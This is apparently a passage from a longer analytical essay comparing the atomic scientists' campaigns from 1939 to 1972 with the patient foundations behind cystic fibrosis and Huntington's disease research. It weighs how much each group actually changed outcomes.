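The Columbia physicists found the same thing in mid-March, as German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. This time Szilard got further with his plan to delay publication. Fermi agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute to wait, although he doubted that secrecy would work. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled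 the terms to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Joliot refused to withhold publication. Weart finds that Joliot believed in openness among scientists, expected rivals to publish, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. The request also came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community, and the French might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. On 22 April, Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. A British physicist then decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the war office. Weart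 judges that the plan came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

French cooperation would probably have caused a delay of months. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing the difficult experiment of counting neutrons, so a pact between them could have held for a while. But in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) finds that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of fission becoming public. He concludes that the idea was very easy to discover by then, and that physicists in other countries would have gone on to test it.

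The campaign was more successful in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper on how neutrons could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Szilard convinced him to delay publishing it. The US government still left censorship to the physicists, so Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Germany was defeating France at the time, and the editors agreed. Within weeks, Breit and his colleagues controlled what American physicists published on fission.

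There is little evidence that this censorship prevented much. According to Ord, German scientists had worked out the case for plutonium by July 1940 anyway. A Berkeley group published the first step towards plutonium before Breit's system started, but Soviet scientists didn't notice that paper until three years later. However, they noticed in 1940 that the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from American journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

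### The withheld graphite measurement

Szilard's best claim to have hindered Germany concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Szilard wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard.

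In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested the best German graphite and concluded that even the purest carbon would absorb too many neutrons. German reactor work then relied on heavy water, mostly from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing the American figure for carbon's absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord also thinks withholding it probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water. He notes that Soviet scientists did publish accurate measurements in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and that the Germans seem to have missed them, but a paper by Fermi would have been harder to miss.

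Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a different explanation of the German decision. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German programme, had predicted that pure carbon would have a neutron absorption of 3 millibarns, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe's figure was 7.5, give or take 1. Part of his error came from an inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which the Americans also used, and most of the rest came from boron in the graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil a reactor. The German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, while the American grades had between 1.4 and 3.4 on corrected figures.

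The withheld figure, a value near 3, might have corrected the Germans' mistake by suggesting that something other than carbon was absorbing Bothe's neutrons, but Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen traced the absorption to boron by April 1941 without it. An army review acknowledged his finding in February 1942 but still rejected graphite, because the reviewers thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the cleanest raw material, in January 1940, and it needed its remaining coke for steel. The Americans themselves did not have good enough graphite until 1942, when they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and the government took over a manufacturer's production to process it.

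This evidence makes Weart's suggestion unlikely. The American figure might have kept the Germans interested in graphite for longer, but it would not have given them any clean coke. Grace concludes much the same about Szilard's secrecy as a whole. According to MIRI's summary, his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The secrecy also hindered the Allies, since British scientists had wrongly dismissed graphite too, until the Americans corrected them.

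### The letter to Roosevelt and the bomb project

While Szilard was trying to keep discoveries from Germany, he was also trying to interest the American government in them. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of German research and urged an American response. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Popular histories often treat the letter as the origin of the atomic bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits it with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

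Wellerstein told Grace that he doubts the letter had much effect on when the bomb arrived. The uranium committee's first funds came to $6,000, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account, released in August 1945. By about 1941 American officials believed that reactors were feasible but that bombs would take too much effort. A British report changed their minds by concluding that the United States could build one. Lyman Briggs, the committee's chair, had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, therefore flew over to find out what had happened and made the case in person. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, then took control of the work and sped it up.

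Ord gives Szilard the largest role in getting the government involved, but Ord's spending figures fit Wellerstein's account. The American programme spent about $15 million in the three years before the government made a major commitment in late 1942, and more than 100 times as much in the three years after.

Fear of a German bomb sped up the American one through research in Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, realised how little uranium-235 a bomb might need. In a secret memorandum to the British government, they argued that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another. The memorandum started the research that led to the British report, whose conclusions Oliphant later pressed on the Americans. Ord thinks that some of the individuals involved may have changed the date of a working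 bomb by a year or more.

The project almost certainly made no difference to its original aim of forestalling a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test, and its scientists had never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Historians still argue about why, but none of the causes described here depended on an American bomb. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, a reply to a review by the historian Mark Walker, stresses Heisenberg's mistaken calculation that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235. Park and colleagues stress shortages and the army's decision in 1942 to hand the research to a civilian ministry. Ord emphasises the loss of talent, since half of the German nuclear physicists with cited work before 1933 emigrated.

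The scientists could not have known in 1939 that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks it was reasonable to race, because Germany had started early and had the industrial capacity to build one, having spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing."

By late 1944, it was clear that Germany had no bomb. *Rotblat Account* explains that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American weapon, left before Christmas because his reason for working on it no longer existed. In an essay that Miller (2005) quotes, he wrote that he had joined only to deter a German bomb and had never imagined using one, even against Germany. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Security officers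 accused him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to *Rotblat* (2009), so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider.

The scientists who stayed had reasons to continue, since Japan was still fighting and a usable weapon was months away. But this was goal displacement on a large scale, because people who had joined to deter a German bomb were now finishing a bomb for their government to use against Japan, which was not close to having its own.

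The atomic scientists' success also made the next danger worse, because Soviet spies copied much of their technical work. Ord concludes that this work greatly accelerated the development of Soviet nuclear weapons. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "pessimization" for when people produce the opposite of their stated goals, and the bomb project comes close to that.

### The use of the bomb and its control

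*Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how many of the scientists began to worry about a postwar nuclear arms race as the fear of a German bomb faded. Bohr wanted to prevent one by making the Soviet Union a partner in the project, and he was famous enough to present his plan to both Roosevelt and Churchill. Roosevelt liked the idea, but Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked it. In hindsight the plan risked little, because spies were already sending the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

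Szilard tried to see Roosevelt in the spring of 1945, but the president died before they could meet. In June he and several colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory, on a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck, produced the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would require, and they wanted the bomb demonstrated in an uninhabited place first. But four senior scientists who advised the government, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, could not think of a demonstration that was likely to end the war. Officials who preferred to use the bomb therefore had scientific advice to support them.

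In July Szilard circulated a petition to President Truman. The first version opposed any use of the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum, while the later one said that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified until the United States had published its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. About 70 scientists signed. The petition went through army channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Neither the petition nor the Franck Report had any traceable effect on the decision to use the bomb. Both came when the weapon was nearly ready and the planning was far advanced, and the petitioners could reach Truman only through the organisation that had built the bomb.

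The scientists did much better after the war on the narrower question of who would run atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted and its sponsors wanted to pass quickly. It would have let serving military officers hold the top posts and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge went to Washington to lobby against it, and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman signed an amended version as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The act gave a commission of five civilians control of atomic energy, including weapons production.

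The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which established civilian control, was the scientists' clearest political victory. The War Department's May–Johnson bill seemed likely to pass until they objected, so their effect on the final law was probably large. But some of Truman's own officials also disliked the bill, and civilian control might have come later without the scientists.

Its effect on the danger that worried the scientists was much smaller. The civilian commission built more than 1,000 nuclear weapons within about seven years. The Act also kept strict secrecy, which had grown out of Szilard's own campaign. Wellerstein told Grace that this campaign had created the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds, which the government and then the army took over. Those who set it up expected it to be temporary. By 1945 many atomic scientists wanted openness between countries,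 but the secrecy system they had helped to create made that harder.

International control failed completely, although it had influential supporters and the idea was common in the early postwar years, even among military men. Bush had urged it on the secretary of war during the war, and in September 1945 he warned Truman that the alternative was a secret arms race. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take charge of dangerous atomic work everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments for violators. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

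### Pugwash and the treaties of 1963 and 1972

After the scientists failed to prevent an arms race with the Soviet Union, some of them began talking with Soviet scientists. The Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat helped organise, began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Participants came as private individuals, but many advised their governments. The claim that these meetings worked rests largely on two later treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited defences against long-range missiles.

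In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists influenced Soviet policy on both subjects. According to a review in Physics Today, official institutions in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, but Evangelista traces in great detail how Nikita Khrushchev's approach to a test ban changed. One episode shows how such influence could work. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests, which would reduce the number of foreign inspectors needed. In December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy a small number of these stations.

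But that offer applied to a ban on all tests, which the two governments never agreed to because they could not settle on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so it needed no stations or inspectors. The superpowers also had their own reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both, the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout, and a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. Neither had to stop testing, and both carried out hundreds of underground tests afterwards.

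The ABM Treaty is better evidence of persuasion, because the Soviet position changed so much. When the American government suggested limits on missile defence in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea that defensive weapons could be a problem. American arms control experts had been telling Soviet colleagues that missile defences would lead each side to build more missiles to overcome them. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which was consistent with this argument.

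The same change has other explanations. Missile defences were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, and the United States was by then planning a system that might have outclassed the Soviet one. Kaufman's *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy* tested competing models of Soviet policy and found that organisational politics best explained why Moscow agreed to the treaty. Even if Soviet leaders acted out of interest, they first had to see missile defence as against their interests, and in 1967 their premier did not. Scientists may have supplied the reasoning that persuaded them, perhaps a few years before cost and American competition would have.

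Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, argues that a transnational community of disarmament supporters considerably influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and strategic defence in the 1980s. After 1989 its members were freer to promote their views but less able to get them adopted. This fits a system in which few people could reach the leadership, but a leader who accepted an idea could impose it. It would also fit a leader who listened to advisers who already agreed with him, so it does not show that the scientists changed anyone's mind.

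Better records of what Soviet leaders thought would help decide between these accounts. Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope, according to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes from Russian Peace and Democracy. In an ISSF forum on Pugwash, he said that newer research gives a much fuller account of the Soviet side than he had been able to give. For now, the scientists' effect on the ABM Treaty is plausible and partly traceable, while their effect on the 1963 treaty is harder to separate from the other pressures on both governments to agree to it.

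Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, reports that the global number of nuclear weapons is rising for the first time since the end of the Cold War. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is the outcome these scientists most wanted. Deterrence and luck are rival explanations, though, and nobody has a good way to measure how much each factor, including the scientists' work, contributed.

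### Who could block each attempt

Across these attempts, the scientists' commitment varied less than the number of outsiders whose consent they needed. In 1939 one laboratory in Paris defeated the secrecy plan on its own. By the summer of 1940 France was falling and the important papers were American, so Breit needed only the agreement of colleagues and editors who now shared his fear. Civilian control required a majority in Congress and the president's signature. International control required Stalin's consent, and he had his own bomb programme and good intelligence about the American one.

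Access to decision-makers helped, but Bohr and Bush had more of it than Szilard ever did and still could not get international control. Timing also mattered, because the scientists who opposed the May–Johnson bill acted while Congress was still deciding and could support a rival bill. The Chicago scientists petitioned when the decision was nearly made, and they were asking their government to hold back a weapon it had spent almost $2 billion to build.

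Unlike the failed attempts, the bomb project had a specific technical finding from Frisch and Peierls, Oliphant to bring the British conclusions to people who could act on them, and a wartime government ready to pay. These advantages gave the scientists a large effect, but whether that effect was good depended on whether Germany was close to a bomb. The people who most feared a German bomb had the least reason to delay the work until they knew.

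## Patient groups and the search for drugs: cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease

The atomic scientists needed governments to agree with them, and often failed because a government refused. Families who want a drug for an inherited disease rarely face opposition to their goal. Their main obstacle is tractability, meaning how much progress added effort can make on a problem with the knowledge and tools of the time.

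The families behind research on cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease organised early, recruited able scientists and helped to find the genes responsible, in 1989 for cystic fibrosis and 1993 for Huntington's. By late 2026 most Americans with cystic fibrosis could take drugs that correct much of the underlying fault, but there was still no approved drug that slows Huntington's disease.

### Cystic fibrosis

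Cystic fibrosis fills the lungs with thick mucus, which traps bacteria and leads to infections that gradually destroy the lungs. A child develops it only by inheriting a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent. American parents founded what became the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation in 1955. Canadian parents founded their own organization in 1960, when affected children had a life expectancy of five years, according to Cystic Fibrosis Canada.

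The US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation worked on care long before it could do much about the cause. It accredited specialist clinics and in 1966 set up a registry of their patients, described in its *CF Foundation Patient Registry*. It also helped fund the search for the gene, which groups led by Lap-Chee Tsui and John Riordan in Toronto and Francis Collins in Michigan found in 1989.

The obvious next step was to put a healthy copy of the gene into patients' lungs, and researchers began trying this in 1993. But lungs are good at keeping out viruses, including those used to deliver the gene, and more than thirty years later there is still no approved gene therapy for cystic fibrosis. Searching for ordinary chemicals that would repair the faulty protein did work, though fewer people had expected it to.

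Aurora Biosciences had machines that could test thousands of chemicals a day on living cells. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation gave the company a small contract in 1998 and in 2000 committed more than $40 million over five years. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001 and took over the project. The foundation continued to fund it, paying about $150 million in all in return for a share of future sales. In January 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the project's first drug, ivacaftor, for a mutation that about 4% of patients carry. In October 2019 it approved a three-drug combination, sold as Trikafta, that is suitable for about 90% of patients.

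### How the drugs repair the channel

The gene carries instructions for a protein called CFTR, which forms a channel in the surface of cells that line the airways. When the channel opens, chloride flows through it and water follows, which keeps mucus thin. The flow depends on two quantities multiplied together:

chloride flow ∝ (number of channels at the surface) × (share of the time each one is open).

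Ivacaftor first treated a mutation that leaves the number of channels roughly normal, but the channels almost never open. The drug is a potentiator, which means it attaches to a channel already at the surface and keeps it open for longer. In the main trial of 161 patients, ivacaftor raised lung function within 24 weeks by about 10 percentage points more than a placebo.

The most common mutation, F508del, does more damage. It removes one amino acid from the protein, which then misfolds, and the cell destroys most of it before it reaches the cell surface. The few channels that reach the surface don't open often enough. A corrector is a drug that binds to the protein and stabilizes it as it folds, so that more channels reach the surface.

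Patients with F508del need both kinds of drug because too few channels reach the cell surface and those that do open too rarely. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the normal number reach the surface and each opens a third as often as normal. The flow is then less than 2% of normal. A potentiator that fully restores opening raises the flow only to 5%, because there are still so few channels. A corrector that raises the number of channels to 45% of normal raises the flow to 15%. Together, the two drugs raise it to 45%. That would probably be enough, since patients' parents have only one working copy of the gene and are healthy.

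The first real correctors were weaker. The first combination, approved in 2015, had one corrector and improved lung function by only about 3 points. Trikafta has two, which attach to different parts of the protein, and it improved lung function by about 14 points over a placebo.

### What happened to survival

Progress against cystic fibrosis is usually measured by median predicted survival, the age that half of the babies born with the disease in a given period should reach if treatment doesn't change. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *2024 Patient Registry Highlights* puts it at 65 for Americans born between 2020 and 2024. The foundation's figure for births in 2000–2004 was 34, followed by 38, 40 and 46 for the next three five-year periods.

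Drugs that act on the channel can't explain the rise from 34 to 40, because the first arrived only in 2012 and suited few patients. Better clinics and infection treatment probably explain it, and the foundation had worked on both for decades. The jump from 46 to 65 came with Trikafta. The foundation's chief medical officer lists several causes for the whole increase, including earlier diagnosis and screening for complications, but those improved gradually, and transplant numbers fell much faster. Anato, Lafourcade and Bessou (2026) report in *Bilan des données 2025* that surgeons in France performed nearly 80 lung transplants a year on people with the disease before the three-drug combination and about ten a year afterwards. Across 20 European countries, Orenti (2026) finds that average lung function among adults without a transplant rose from 66% to 79% of the predicted healthy level between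 2014 and 2024.

The figure of 65 is still a forecast for small children. Half of the Americans with cystic fibrosis whose deaths the registry recorded in 2022 died before the age of 37, and in Britain the Cystic Fibrosis Trust's *2024 Registry report highlights* gives a median age at death of 42. These people grew up without the new drugs, and some had mutations that don't respond to them. In 2024, 7.3% of Americans in the registry were ineligible for any of the drugs because of age or genotype, and their median survival may be more than a decade lower.

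This is a large but partial success by the foundation's own standard, because it wanted to cure the disease and patients instead take pills for life.

### How much the foundation changed

The foundation deserves more credit for these drugs than most patient groups could claim. In 2000 no large company was screening for drugs that repair the channel. The disease was rare, the approach was unproven, and Vertex had bought Aurora for its technology rather than its interest in cystic fibrosis. The foundation's money lowered Vertex's cost of continuing the work. The foundation also built a network of clinics that could run trials, and its registry helped locate patients with particular mutations.

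But the drugs would probably have come eventually. Academic laboratories were looking for similar chemicals, some with the foundation's money, and anyone could buy the screening machines. Drug companies were also learning that they could charge hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for a drug that treats a rare disease, which would have made cystic fibrosis attractive to them by about 2010. Without the foundation, the drugs might have arrived five to ten years later, though this is only a reasonable guess. A delay that long would often have been fatal for people whose lungs were failing.

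The foundation spread its money over several approaches. Besides Aurora, it backed gene therapy and a drug called ataluren, which failed in trials. Its success with Aurora therefore doesn't show that it knew which approach would work.

In 2014 the foundation sold most of its rights to future royalties for $3.3 billion, about 22 times what it had paid into the project. Until the sale, it had a conflict of interest, because it represented patients but earned more when their drugs cost more. Trikafta's list price at launch was about $311,000 a year, and critics thought the conflict had made the foundation too quiet about prices. The foundation still seems to be pursuing its original aim. In late 2025 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Research and care update* (2025) announced up to $11 million for an inhaled gene therapy. Another of the foundation's updates that autumn reported a further $3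 million for a treatment that could help people whom Trikafta does not.

### Huntington's disease: finding the gene

Huntington's disease usually begins in middle age. It destroys control of movement, then thinking and memory, and kills people within about 15 to 20 years. One faulty copy of the gene is enough to cause it, so each child of an affected parent has an even chance of developing it.

Milton Wexler, a psychoanalyst in Los Angeles, founded the Hereditary Disease Foundation in 1968, after doctors diagnosed his wife with Huntington's disease. He brought together young scientists from different fields for informal workshops. His daughter Nancy, who was at risk of inheriting the disease, became a neuropsychologist and helped lead the search for the gene.

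Finding the Huntington's gene required large families, and the largest lived in villages around Lake Maracaibo in Venezuela. From 1981 Nancy Wexler led yearly expeditions there, and her team eventually drew up a family tree of more than 18,000 people and took blood from thousands of them. The researchers were looking for a marker, a stretch of DNA that differs from person to person and lies close to the gene. If relatives with the disease nearly always share one version of a marker and healthy relatives have another, the gene must be nearby.

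James Gusella's group in Boston found a genetic marker for Huntington's disease on chromosome 4 in 1983. It was among the first dozen or so they tried, and they might easily have needed to try hundreds. Finding the gene itself took another ten years and a collaboration between six research groups.

The families almost certainly sped up the discovery of the Huntington's gene. They paid for much of the early work, and the marker would have been harder to confirm without the Venezuelan samples. But other researchers found the genes for several inherited diseases by similar methods in the late 1980s, and maps of the human genome were improving quickly. Without the families, someone would very likely still have found the gene by the end of the 1990s.

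The marker was also valuable beyond Huntington's disease, because it showed that researchers could locate a disease gene without knowing what its protein did. Another by-product of the search was a test that tells people at risk whether they will develop the disease, though most of them have chosen not to take it. Neither the marker nor the test was the treatment that the Wexlers had set out to find.

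### Huntington's disease: the failed trials

The Huntington's disease gene contains a short DNA sequence that repeats, and people with 40 or more repeats develop the disease if they live long enough. The repeats lengthen a protein called huntingtin, and the longer version is harmful. Researchers knew this in 1993 but still had no clear idea what a drug should do.

Huntington's researchers tried supplements first, on the theory that affected brain cells were short of energy. Trials of coenzyme Q10, with 609 participants, and creatine, with 553, both ended early in 2014 because neither looked likely to work. Later drugs targeted the cause of the disease. Tominersen, from Ionis and Roche, is a short strand of genetic material that reduces cells' production of the huntingtin protein. Early trials showed that it lowered levels of the protein in spinal fluid, and many families became very hopeful.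 Roche then gave tominersen or a placebo to 791 people and stopped dosing in March 2021. Patients on the most frequent dosing schedule had done worse than those on the placebo.

This trial was a disappointment, but through it the Huntington's community corrected its own hopes. Families who badly wanted the drug to work had volunteered for a randomised trial large enough to show that it was not helping.

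### The gene therapy AMT-130

The Dutch-American company uniQure took a more drastic approach to lowering huntingtin. Surgeons infuse a single dose of its gene therapy, AMT-130, into the striatum, the region deep in the brain that the disease damages first. The therapy gives cells there instructions to make a small piece of RNA that silences the huntingtin gene.

The evidence comes from two small trials described by uniQure (2026). The American trial randomly assigned 26 patients to a high dose (10), a low dose (6) or a sham operation (10). For the first 12 months, neither patients nor assessors were supposed to know who had received which treatment. Four control patients later received the therapy. The European trial had no control group and gave the therapy to another 13 people, 7 of them at the high dose.

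In September 2025 uniQure reported that 12 high-dose patients had declined 75% more slowly over three years than similar people who had not received the therapy, as measured by a composite score for movement, thinking and daily function. The comparison group came from Enroll-HD, a separate study that follows people with the disease without treating them. Statisticians compared patients with people who had similar propensity scores, which use characteristics recorded at the start to estimate how likely each person would be to belong to the treated group. This balances the two groups only on what the study recorded, so they may still differ in other ways, such as the determination or family support that gets someone into a brain surgery trial.

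A year later uniQure released longer results, with an updated comparison group of 1,337 people.

| | Patients on high dose | Their average change | Change in comparison group | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At three years | 15 | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% |
| At four years | 12 | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% (not significant) |

The company blames much of the weaker four-year result on missing data. By then 53% of the comparison group's data was missing, and the people who left had been declining faster than those who stayed, so the group looked healthier than it should have. That may well be true, but it explains only the comparison group's figures, and the average decline in the treated patients also more than tripled between the two rows. Some of that increase may come from the three patients who had not yet reached four years, and with so few people a couple of bad cases can change the average a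 lot.

Other results are more encouraging. Daily function alone declined 61% more slowly than in the comparison group at four years. The level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release was only 4% above its starting level, and this measurement doesn't depend on anyone's hopes. Patients on the high dose also did better than those on the low dose, but the low-dose patients declined by 1.94 points on the composite score, more than the untreated comparison group for the high dose. The gap between doses could therefore partly reflect an unlucky low-dose group.

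### Regulators and families

The FDA has changed its mind about this evidence twice. In November 2025 it told uniQure that it no longer considered the comparison with Enroll-HD adequate as the main evidence for approval, although the company said the two had agreed on the method beforehand. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that an unnamed product, widely assumed to be AMT-130, had shown no benefit by the end of its randomised period, according to BioSpace's *UniQure files for FDA, UK approval of first gene therapy*. That period lasted only a year, and Huntington's progresses slowly, so a real benefit could have been too small to detect.

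The FDA wanted another trial with pretend surgery, which many experts and patient groups considered unethical. In June 2026, about a month after Makary left, the agency accepted the three-year data as a basis for an application. uniQure applied in the United States and Britain in September. HDBuzz, a research news site for affected families, reports in *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* that the FDA accepted the application for review on 2 November and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. A confirmatory trial of about 200 people should begin screening patients by the end of 2026. Around two-thirds will receive the therapy and the rest will receive ordinary care.

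HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* links the FDA's reconsideration to the community's engagement. The change of leadership is at least as good an explanation, and nobody outside the agency can easily separate the effects of the two. If families did help to change the decision, they made approval more likely, but that doesn't make the drug more likely to work. Their pressure could help patients who can't wait three years for a better trial, but it could also lead them to have brain surgery that doesn't help them. The new trial will leave some doubt about whether the drug works, because patients will know whether they have had the operation, and the main measure is how well they manage everyday tasks.

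### Why the results differ

The two diseases differ in at least five ways that might explain why one community has its drugs and the other does not.

Cystic fibrosis comes from a channel that does too little, and partly restoring its function helps. Huntington's disease, by contrast, comes mainly from a harmful form of a protein that cells need in its normal form. A drug for Huntington's therefore has to reduce the protein without removing too much of the normal form, and nobody yet knows how much to reduce it.

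Drug developers also knew what to measure in cystic fibrosis. Aurora's scientists put the faulty channel into cells with a dye that responded to electrical changes when chloride moved, so they could see within minutes whether a chemical had helped. They then tested the promising chemicals on airway cells from lungs removed from patients during transplants. Huntington's researchers had cell tests too, such as tests for clumps of huntingtin, but did not know whether reducing the clumps would help a patient. Basic facts about the disease remained unknown for decades. In 2025, Handsaker, Kashin and colleagues reported in *Long somatic DNA-repeat expansion drives neurodegeneration in Huntington's disease* that the DNA repeats keep increasing in some brain cells throughout life and seem to do most of their damage only after there are more than about 150. If that is right, some earlier drugs were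 aimed at the wrong stage of the disease.

The affected organs also differ. A pill can deliver a drug to the lungs through the blood, but most large molecules can't get from the blood into the brain. Damaged lungs can recover some function within weeks, while dead brain cells don't return, so Huntington's trials take longer. The main ivacaftor trial produced a clear result in 24 weeks with 161 people, whereas the next AMT-130 trial needs about 200 people for three years.

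Money is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation was much richer than the Wexlers' foundation in the 1980s and 1990s. But since the early 2000s the CHDI Foundation has spent about $100 million a year on Huntington's research without yet getting a drug that slows the disease. The Aurora contract covered five years of work and cost less than half of what CHDI spends in one. After 2012, however, ivacaftor's sales helped to pay for the drugs that followed it, and Huntington's researchers never had an early success of that kind.

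Patient numbers explain even less. Around 40,000 Americans have cystic fibrosis, and a similar number, probably slightly more, have symptoms of Huntington's disease. But researchers could reach people with cystic fibrosis more easily. The cystic fibrosis registry was more than 40 years old when Enroll-HD began, and many families with Huntington's disease hid it from employers and insurers.

All of these differences predict the same two outcomes, so two cases can't show which mattered most. Other inherited diseases help separate the effects of two of the differences.

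| | Protein the drug must restore | Protein the drug must reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the brain and spinal cord | Cystic fibrosis: ivacaftor, 2012 | Hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis: patisiran, 2018 |
| In the brain and spinal cord | Spinal muscular atrophy: nusinersen, 2016 | Huntington's disease: nothing that slows it |

A good drug is possible for a disease caused by a harmful protein, and for one that affects the nervous system. In transthyretin amyloidosis, the harmful protein comes mostly from the liver, and patisiran stops the liver from making it. Spinal muscular atrophy, a disease of nerve cells, used to kill most babies who had it severely. Nusinersen, which is injected into the spinal fluid, restores the protein they lack. Ionis discovered both nusinersen and tominersen, which uses similar chemistry and is also injected into the spinal fluid.

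Huntington's disease may be so hard to treat because the striatum lies deep in the brain, because researchers were long unsure how the protein does its damage, or because of a combination of obstacles. The table also includes only diseases with well-known outcomes. Duchenne muscular dystrophy would be grouped with cystic fibrosis, since patients lack a muscle protein, and their families have been equally determined. Researchers identified the gene in the 1980s, but treatments so far have had modest effects. The missing protein is among the largest in the body, and there is no partly working version that a pill could repair.

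Motivation, at least, explains very little of the difference in outcome between the two communities, because both were highly motivated. On the log-uniform model described earlier, the cystic fibrosis community could organise enough effort to reach its threshold, while the threshold for Huntington's disease was higher by an unknown amount. No one could have known this in 1993. Huntington's researchers had found their marker two years before anyone found one for cystic fibrosis, and an observer in 1984 might reasonably have expected them to have more success.

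### Larger samples: whether advocacy moves money

Roughly 95% of the several thousand known rare diseases have no approved drug, and many of them have a foundation started by patients' families. Cystic fibrosis is famous partly because it does have approved drugs. Studies of many diseases avoid some of this selection effect, though each covers only part of the process by which families' efforts lead to drugs.

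In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Best compared advocacy organisations' lobbying spending with federal research funding for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Each additional $1,000 spent on lobbying for a disease was associated with about $25,000 more in research funding for it the following year.

That return looks enormous, but some of it may not be an effect of lobbying. Groups have most reason to lobby when scientists have just made a discovery or when Congress is already sympathetic, and either could bring in money even without lobbying. Looking at funding in the year after the lobbying makes it less likely that the money caused the lobbying, but doesn't rule out a shared cause.

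Best also argues that advocacy changed how politicians allocated research money across all diseases. As patient groups multiplied, politicians came to see patients, rather than scientists, as the beneficiaries of that money. They began to compare diseases by dollars per death and to favour patients who seemed blameless. Diseases that the public associated with smoking or drinking, such as lung cancer and cirrhosis, lost out. A group can therefore win money for its own disease while the combined effect of all the groups harms another. Her estimates also cannot separate new money from money taken from other diseases, which matters for judging whether patient groups as a whole make cures more likely.

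### Larger samples: whether money leads to drugs

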